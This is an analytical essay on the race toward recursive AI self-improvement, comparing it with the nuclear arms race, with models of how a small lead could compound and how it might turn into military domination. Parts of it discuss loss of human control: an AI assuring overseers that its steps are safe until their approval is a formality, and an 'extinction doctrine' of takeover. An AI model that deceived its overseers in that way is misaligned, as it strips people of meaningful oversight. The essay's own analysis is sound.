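# The race to recursive self-improvement and its comparison with the nuclear arms race

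## The argument in outline

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. No company has yet made an AI that can do this without human help, but several are trying. Many people who build or study AI argue that whoever succeeds first, with enough computing power, will gain a lead that nobody can close. Rivals who accept this argument have a reason to start early and take risks they would refuse without competition. In July 2026, Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the situation with the making of the first atomic bomb.

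Zhao was one of more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies who signed a statement asking the U.S. government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026). In a comment on the statement, included in akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Zhao wrote that American companies could coordinate with one another, perhaps easily, but that "a geopolitical arms race with China" was a much larger threat. Zhao noted that scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, had thought their test might ignite the atmosphere and had run it anyway. Zhao argued that states competing over AI might likewise accept "terribly excessive safety risks", which could lead to the destruction of key infrastructure or the disempowerment of humanity.

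The comment combines two parts of nuclear history that are easy to confuse. One is the arms race between states. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union followed in 1949, and each then armed against the other for decades. The danger was that the rivals might attack each other, and it lasted as long as the rivalry did.

The other is a decision about a single test. Before July 1945, some of the project's physicists had asked whether a nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air and kill everyone on Earth. (It could not, and the worry was about fusion, not the burning of oxygen that Zhao mentions.) That disaster would have required no enemy action, so the threat of retaliation could not have prevented it, and the only protection was the physicists' own calculation.

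AI could resemble only one of these cases. Two states could fight over AI systems that never escape anyone's control, and a company with no rival could still run an experiment that ends in catastrophe. Zhao fears a combination of the two, in which rivalry is the reason for going ahead with the experiment.

### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Most are large language models, programs that write text and computer code and can operate other software. The core of such a model is a neural network, a huge array of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the network predicts text well and, in later stages, completes tasks well.

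*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides the work of building an AI model into research and engineering. Researchers begin with an idea, such as a change to the network's design or a new kind of training data. They or the engineers turn it into code, try it on a small model, and decide from the results what to try next. Ideas that do well in these tests go into a large training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months. Nearly every step uses compute, the computing power available for training AI, running it and testing research ideas.

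AI systems already do much of this work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust. This is partial RSI, in which AI does much of the work on its successor but the process would stop without a human contribution. As of June 2026, Anthropic had not reached full RSI, which needs no human contribution, and did not regard it as inevitable.

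The border between the two is blurry. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) recalls taking part in a working group in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. The group quickly found that it had to settle what it meant by the term. Humans who only supply more hardware and approve each step are still involved, but their approval is a formality if they no longer understand what they are approving and the AI assures them that it is safe.

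The distinction matters to a race because it affects speed. While people must do some of the steps, the process has to wait for them. Anthropic expects that under full RSI, the pace would depend entirely on how much compute is available and how quickly the AI finds more efficient ways to use it. A small trial by Conitzer illustrates the role of compute. As an ordinary user, Conitzer gave an AI a single general instruction to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI carried out every step and tried a range of improvements when asked. The resulting model was still poor, which Conitzer attributed to its small scale. The trial provides little evidence about whether AI can find the new ideas that a better successor would require. But someone who gave the same instruction inside a leading company would have vastly more chips available.

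### Where the idea came from

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces the expectation that machines will surpass humans to 1951, when the British computing pioneer Alan Turing said that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, described how this could happen in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He suggested that a sufficiently good machine could be put to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, he said, and it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

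Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often omit this condition.

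Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because his steps imply that improvement could continue past the human level but don't establish how fast. If each generation is much harder to design than the one before, the sequence could slow down. The intelligence explosion that matters for a race is a period in which RSI sharply accelerates AI progress. Showing that this would happen requires a further argument about how the difficulty of design grows from one generation to the next.

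Good's argument did not include rivals either, though he later came to think they decided the outcome. The 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In biographical notes from 1998, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's longtime assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

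The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the explosion to power in *Superintelligence* (2014). Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom compared how long an AI takes to climb from the human level to superintelligence with how far apart in time rival projects are. For six strategic technologies of the Cold War, beginning with the atomic bomb, the gap between the leader and the next country ran from about one month to about sixty. If the climb takes days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else has started.

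A slower climb might be enough. In one of Bostrom's examples, it takes a year. After nine months the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three months later it reaches superintelligence. A rival that starts six months after the leader is still three months short of the first milestone when the leader reaches the second. The lead, meaning the time a follower needs to reach the front-runner's current capability, may still be six months, but the leader now has a superintelligence while the rival's system still depends on human engineers. Bostrom thought such a gap could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let it dominate the whole world.

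The economist Robin Hanson objected almost at once, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson argued that intelligence is a large collection of separate skills, improved by innovators all over the world who sell one another their results. If better software helps everyone else's research nearly as much as it helps the leader's, the leader does not pull away. Hanson compared Bostrom's picture to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the city square. Part of this objection is out of date, because Hanson had in mind a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, and the companies now at the frontier are spending on a scale that few governments could match. How much of a leader's progress reaches its rivals is as uncertain as it was in 2014.

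### The five premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI can soon drive its own improvement.
2. With enough compute, this turns a small lead into a large one.
3. A large lead gives its holder power over rivals.
4. Rivals who believe this will race, and will take risks that they would otherwise refuse.
5. The early nuclear age shows how such races go.

"Soon" in premise 1 means within years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60 percent chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Because his company is working on this, Clark has a close view of the evidence and a stake in how others read it.

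Premises 1 to 3 together form the "dominance doctrine" described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), which draws on statements by executives, researchers and strategists. According to the doctrine, once AI does most of the research, the number and ability of human experts no longer limit progress, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, until it can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. The paper quotes a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

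The doctrine also assumes, though the list leaves this out, that the winner can control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents largely agree about the speed and power of the technology but expect humans to lose control of it. If they are right, whoever comes first gains nothing by winning and only determines when humans lose control.

Premise 4 is harder to overturn than the others because it is about belief. A government that wrongly thinks a six-month lead will be decisive has the same reason to hurry as one that is right. An argument against premise 2 or premise 3 therefore weakens the case for racing, but it slows the race only if the racers accept it and expect their rivals to accept it too. People inside the race recognize this pressure. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another of the signatories in akrolsmir's copy, wrote that competition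 by default rewards whichever company or country is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk. Anthropic similarly said that stopping alone would mostly change who the front-runner is.

Premise 5 is evidence for premise 4, not a further step in the argument. One could argue from the first four premises to a dangerous race without mentioning the bomb. But no race to RSI has yet run to its end, and the 1940s and 1950s offer a documented case of governments that feared a rival's new weapon and had to decide how much danger to accept. The arms race is evidence about how rivals treat one another, while the ignition question concerns how a project judges a risk to everyone, so evidence from one does not automatically apply to the other.

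### The players and the games

The race has two levels. Companies compete for customers, money and researchers, while the United States and China compete for economic and military strength. The main companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, along with a growing number of Chinese developers. The American government could ease the competition among its own companies by ordering them all to slow down together, but it has no such authority in China. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that American companies and officials fear slowing down alone would give China the lead.

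Four terms from the study of conflict come up constantly in discussions of the race.

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.
- **Stag hunt, or trust dilemma:** a game in which restraint is each side's best choice if the other is restrained too, and racing is best if the other races.
- **Brinkmanship:** pressing a rival by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.
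- **Preventive attack:** striking or sabotaging a rival now in the expectation that it will be stronger later.

Axios described the companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, and many people in the field use the same label, but others reject it. Conitzer found that which game fits depends on how large the risk from RSI is relative to its benefits, and on whether a second racer adds to the danger or merely shares in it. The choice of game affects the remedy. In a stag hunt, two sides that can convince each other that they will hold back have no reason to race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by cheating, so an agreement needs penalties as well as trust.

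## How self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one

Good's argument left open how fast AI would improve itself. Each generation of AI can do more research than the last, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists compare these two effects with a simple model, and much of the dispute over premises 1 and 2 is about the value of one number in that model.

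### The feedback model

The model holds the number of chips fixed and tracks only software, meaning everything else that makes an AI better: the network's design, the training method, the data and the surrounding code. The level of the software, S, can be pictured as the number of AI researchers of a given quality that a company can run on its chips. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many.

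Let R be the total amount of research up to now. The model assumes that

S = R^r

The exponent r describes the returns to research. Doubling R multiplies S by 1.74 when r is 0.8, by 2 when r is 1, and by 2.30 when r is 1.2.

As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire and pay them. Once AI does all of it, new research arrives at a rate proportional to S, because twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work. To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the workforce is also twice as large as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

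2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before it.

If r is 1.2, a doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last one, from twice the workforce, and takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. The difference soon becomes large:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
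|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 57 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.2 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 0.6 months |

When r is above 1, the model eventually breaks down. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 110 months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that real research has steps that must happen in sequence and that chips have a top speed. So r must fall below 1 at some point, but nobody knows how much better software can get before it does.

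The formula also assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately and in full. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its model uses three quantities: a, the amount by which a better AI could raise research productivity; χ, the fraction of that gain that survives testing and review and reaches the next system; and σ, the amount by which each advance makes the next one harder. Improvements compound if the "reproduction number" χa/σ is above 1, much as a nuclear chain reaction grows only if each fission causes, on average, more than one other.

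Suppose a 1 percent better AI could make research 3 percent more productive, but half of that gain is lost to the time people spend checking the AI's work. Suppose also that the same 1 percent advance makes further progress 2 percent harder. The reproduction number is then 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75, and the effect fades. If the company cuts the loss to a fifth of the gain, the number rises to 1.2, even though the AI itself is no better.

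Delay also limits how fast a lead can grow, because an AI can't help build its successor until somebody has trained and tested it. With a reproduction number of 2, an advantage can at most double once per development cycle, however much research is done during the cycle. Burtsev also shows that rapid progress is poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. More chips and more people can produce rapid progress while the reproduction number is well below 1, and a loop that has only just passed 1 looks like ordinary growth.

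### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe r under full automation, because AI has never done all of its own research, so researchers estimate it from past data. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, OpenAI found that between 2012 and 2017 the compute needed to run image-recognition programs at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 18, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers in the field had doubled every 18 months, r would be 18/15, or 1.2.

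*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, makes this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a piece for the research group Epoch AI, gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI.

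These estimates are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with a loop that fizzles. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which is misleading if important ideas came from neighbouring fields that were growing at a different rate. They thought experiments would do more to settle the question than further analysis of such data.

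Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Eth, Davidson and senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI, worked out what the central estimates imply. They started with software improvements that double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Under full automation, with no other bottlenecks, each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the last. After roughly a year and a half, progress would be ten times faster than today, so a year's worth of progress at the present rate would take about five weeks.

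That figure comes from a more general equation, in which Chan and colleagues assumed that doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of research by about 2.6. This is generous, because large teams more often duplicate one another's work. In the simpler model above, with the same average r of about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months. With r at 1.2 it takes about three years, though either would still be an intelligence explosion.

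Past estimates of r may also be too high because some ideas help large models much more than small ones. If a company discovers such an idea and then trains with far more chips, part of the gain it credits to the idea comes from the chips. In a software-only explosion, the number of chips would barely change. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company triples its training compute in a year. The old methods would have needed 3.3 times as much compute as the new ones to match the new model, but only 2.5 times as much at the previous year's scale.

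Davidson considers the effect small, but when the example is converted into growth rates, it lowers r by about a quarter, enough to turn 1.2 into 0.9. The numbers are made up, so the example doesn't show that the true value is below 1, only that the lower estimates are close to that threshold.

Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made to a model after its main training run, and they treat a smarter AI researcher as no more than the equivalent of several average ones. The evidence favours an r above 1, but not strongly enough to rely on. AI companies have better data, and Davidson has asked them to publish it.

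### Why a constant lead becomes a growing gap

Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles once a year, the leader's software is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as the follower's. If both companies speed up until capability doubles every month, the follower is still three months behind, but the leader's software is now 2^3, or 8, times as capable.

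With the starting point that Chan and colleagues used, a three-month lead is worth a factor of 1.6 today and would be worth about 100 after a tenfold speed-up. If r is below 1, the gap shrinks instead. Once a doubling takes five years, three months amount to 3.5 percent. (These are multiples of S, and whether they would give anyone power over a rival is the subject of premise 3.)

The calculation depends on the lead staying at three months. Hanson doubted that it would, because innovators learn from one another. But copying keeps a follower close only if it speeds up along with the leader's progress. If a company always needs three months to reproduce the leader's methods, the gap still grows from 1.19 to 8.

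In Burtsev's model, the whole field can also take off together. In one scenario, three laboratories each have a reproduction number below 1 but share so much that improvements compound across the group. They get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for a group of more secretive laboratories. The parameters are illustrative, but the scenario shows that an explosion need not be confined to the company that was ahead when it began.

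OpenAI's progress sped up before Anthropic's did, but its lead did not last. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The change came roughly when companies began to train models to reason at length before they answer. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted that this speed-up came from the models of OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and overtook OpenAI's. OpenAI's faster growth had come from a technique that another company could also learn. No AI was yet doing most of the research, so the episode doesn't refute premise 2, but it is a reason not to assume that every acceleration starts a permanent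 lead.

### Whether compute caps the loop

AI systems that do research would need compute both to run and to test their ideas. There would be enough compute to run them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, if an expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

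But 20 million researchers with the same number of chips for experiments would spend much of their time waiting. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace testing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this from data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so a larger workforce could make up for a shortage of chips. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour and compute became strong complements, so extra researchers achieved almost nothing without extra compute. They warned that their data on research compute and wages were limited.

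Whether self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one depends mainly on how large experiments have to be. If tests on a small model can show whether an idea will work on a large one, a company can run a huge number of them, and its AI researchers can learn to design better ones. If ideas have to be tested near full scale, the number of tests is roughly the company's compute divided by the compute used in a frontier training run.

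Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms will relieve the compute shortage by reducing how much compute each experiment needs, as they have in the past. Chan and colleagues object that a company that can train a given model with half the compute will use the compute it saves to train a more powerful one. If experiments must keep up with the frontier, the compute they need will grow as fast as the algorithms improve. Nobody has published the data that would show who is right.

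Training time, like compute, could be a bottleneck. A large training run can take three months or more, so if every generation needs one, a company can produce at most about four generations a year. Companies could get around this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by using efficiency gains to shorten the run.

Improvements in data may be harder to speed up. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models on combinations of methods and data from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods only 3.7 times. Their largest runs were tiny by current standards, so the test would have missed ideas that help only at larger scale. In mathematics and programming, AI can produce its own training data by attempting problems and checking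 the answers, but producing data in biology often requires a laboratory.

Work that AI still can't do also limits how much it can speed up research. If people still do a tenth of a project at their old speed, the project can go at most ten times faster, however fast AI does the rest. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds the same idea into a model of research. Making AI cheaper to run supplies more labour for tasks it can already do, whereas making AI more capable reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Two companies with the same r could therefore have very different prospects, depending on which kind of progress they are making.

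Compute also affects who stays ahead. Suppose r is 1, so that doubling times are constant, and a follower has twice the leader's compute. Its software then doubles in half the time, so it catches up after a period as long as the original lead. When r is above 1, the leader's better software also makes it faster, but a follower can offset this with a much smaller advantage in compute. At an r of 1.2, a follower whose software is eight times worse needs only 1.4 times the leader's compute to grow at the same rate, and one whose software is a hundred times worse needs 2.2 times. Compute matters even more if experiments are the bottleneck. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for a leader with about as much compute as its rivals, but doubtful for one with much less.

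### What the evidence from 2026 shows

Premise 1 is easier to test, because companies can measure how much of their research AI already does. Anthropic published the most detailed public account in June. Its best-known figure, that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of new code, is among the least informative, because code can be long without being useful. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks that number overstates the productivity gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that AI had multiplied their output by about four, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

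Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and tells it to make the program run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so real training runs are unlikely to become 52 times faster, but the differences between the models, and between the models and a person doing the same task, are still striking.

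A second experiment measured judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had each propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated the proposal better 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' proposals were better only about 20 percent of the time.

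The closest thing to a complete research project tested how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which is a problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The agents also worked far more hours than two people can in a week, although getting more hours of work is one reason to automate research.

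These results show that AI can do a lot of research when someone else has defined success. The human share has kept shrinking since then. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that put the share of research and development work AI completed under only high-level supervision at 1 percent in March and 26 percent in August. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. They judged that the productivity gains were not yet large enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

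If AI were already speeding up AI research, one would expect models to be improving faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures for 13 models, all tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

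That does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most progress came from later training. AI therefore improved rapidly while the line was flat, and the bend exaggerates the change. The set of test code was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement.

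Even if the bend is real, AI may not have caused it. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research arriving at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas its staff had accumulated and then used chips it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation without insisting that it is true. It fits the public record at least as well as a self-improvement loop does. To distinguish between the two explanations, OpenAI would have to show how much of the gain came from work its researchers could not have done without AI.

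### How soon

Forecasts differ by more than a decade, partly because they are about different events. Clark estimates a more than 60 percent chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues extend a trend from METR, in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continues, AI would have the same success rate by mid-2028 on projects that take a person several months. They treat full automation of AI research within a few years as a serious possibility.

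Patel reached a similar view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier that year, Patel had expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. After AI's rapid advances in mathematics, Patel expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the leading experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published the same month. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

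Clark and Erdil could both be right. An AI might train its own successor in 2028, but superintelligence would still be a long way off if r were 0.8 or if further progress had to wait for chips.

Mathematics may also be a misleading guide. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. Anthropic's results are consistent with the gap they describe. Claude was far better than people at speeding up a program, but it usually chose worse next steps than people who had already chosen well.

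Anthropic replies that AI research depends less on brilliant choices than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic also suspects that good judgement is another skill that AI will fail at for a while and then learn. If AI doesn't learn it, people will still have to choose the problems, and the speed at which they do so will limit the speed of the loop.

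## Whether a lead in AI gives power over rivals

A company whose software is a hundred times as capable as its rival's can't yet give orders to a foreign government, but according to Premise 3, the company or the state behind it soon could. Whether that is true depends on laboratories, factories, armies and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

### What domination would take

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination", and several lesser kinds of success are easy to mistake for it. A company with the best model has a commercial lead, which brings in customers and money but leaves its rivals in business. A country whose AI improves its drones has a military edge and would win more battles, but an enemy could still do it terrible damage. A state can also be the only owner of a new weapon but unable to stop others from building it, as the United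 States was with the atomic bomb until 1949.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race needs a finishing line. Countries don't race for the highest GDP, because a country can live beside a larger economy and may overtake it later. Coming second in AI would likewise be a setback after which a country could keep trying, unless the winner could dominate the world, in which case the loss might be permanent.

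The route from a lead to domination, as Amadori and colleagues reconstruct it from the writings of people who expect it, has four steps:

1. The leader builds AI well ahead of any rival's. It has to keep this AI under control and stop others from copying it.
2. The AI speeds up research on weapons and defences. Much of that work is in physics, engineering and biology, where experiments need equipment and take time.
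3. The leader turns the designs into military power. The candidates include coordinated drone swarms, missile defences, new weapons of mass destruction, and machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy. Most of these need factories, materials and trained units. Cyberattacks need only computers and a way into the target.
4. The leader disarms its rivals before they can respond, or convinces them that it could. This has to work against every nuclear-armed opponent at the first attempt. The leader must then shut down all other AI programmes, or somebody will eventually catch up.

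Success at one step makes the next more likely, because an AI good enough to transform weapons research might also find a way to build factories faster. Multiplying separate probability estimates for each step would therefore be a mistake.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays that has reportedly influenced American policymakers. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he argues, much as Bostrom had, that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He predicts that within years, armies without superintelligence would stand no chance against superhuman hacking and billions of drones. He thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the weaker side, because better sensors would improve missile defence and robot factories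 could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Aschenbrenner proposed using this superiority to reach a settlement with China. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and on the spread of superintelligence. He hoped the offer would also prevent a last-ditch attempt to sabotage the American project.

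Official bodies have taken up parts of the argument. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes the plan as a wide-ranging outline of steps to preserve American advantages in AI. A government could want those advantages for ordinary economic and military reasons, but a crash programme to reach AGI first makes sense mainly if being first gives a decisive advantage over rivals.

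Executives add that if anyone holds such power, it should be democracies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for slower progress and describes building AI too fast as reckless, but he also argues that not building it could leave it to authoritarian powers. Democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. If China pulled ahead, Amodei expects that its projects would run the safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if those risks did not materialize, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

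This fear is hard to dispel because it can persist even if domination is unlikely. A government that puts the chance of domination at one in ten might still refuse to let a rival try. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, list two further arguments in its favour. First, well-behaved AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so delaying it would delay those benefits. Second, safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and perhaps to work for them, so slower progress in AI might also slow progress in safety.

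The argument serves the interests of the companies that make it. OpenAI, for instance, has cited the race with China when opposing restrictions on the use of copyrighted material. This is a reason to check each step of the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Aschenbrenner treats superintelligence as a threshold, so that whoever crosses it can defeat anyone who hasn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is such a threshold. They imagine AI progressing through numbered levels. A state with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI but have no decisive advantage over one with level-29 AI. The AI of 2035 may be able to overwhelm today's armies, but the leader in 2035 will face rivals whose AI is nearly as advanced as its own.

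However, an intelligence explosion could turn even a short lead into a large gap in capability. Suppose domination takes software a thousand times as capable as the rival's, which is about ten doublings. At one doubling every 4.5 months, the starting rate that Chan and colleagues used, the leader would have to be almost four years ahead. If progress were ten times faster, a lead of four and a half months would be enough. The factor of a thousand is invented, and nobody knows the real figure or whether a fixed ratio is the right measure. But the example shows why people who agree about the size of today's lead can disagree completely about its importance.

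Today's lead is a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored models on a common scale and measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November.

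The gap is wider in cybersecurity, and cybersecurity matters more here because it is the way to gain power that doesn't require factories. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) compares the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found a gap of 4 to 7 months. It had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in earlier internal evaluations of open-weight models.

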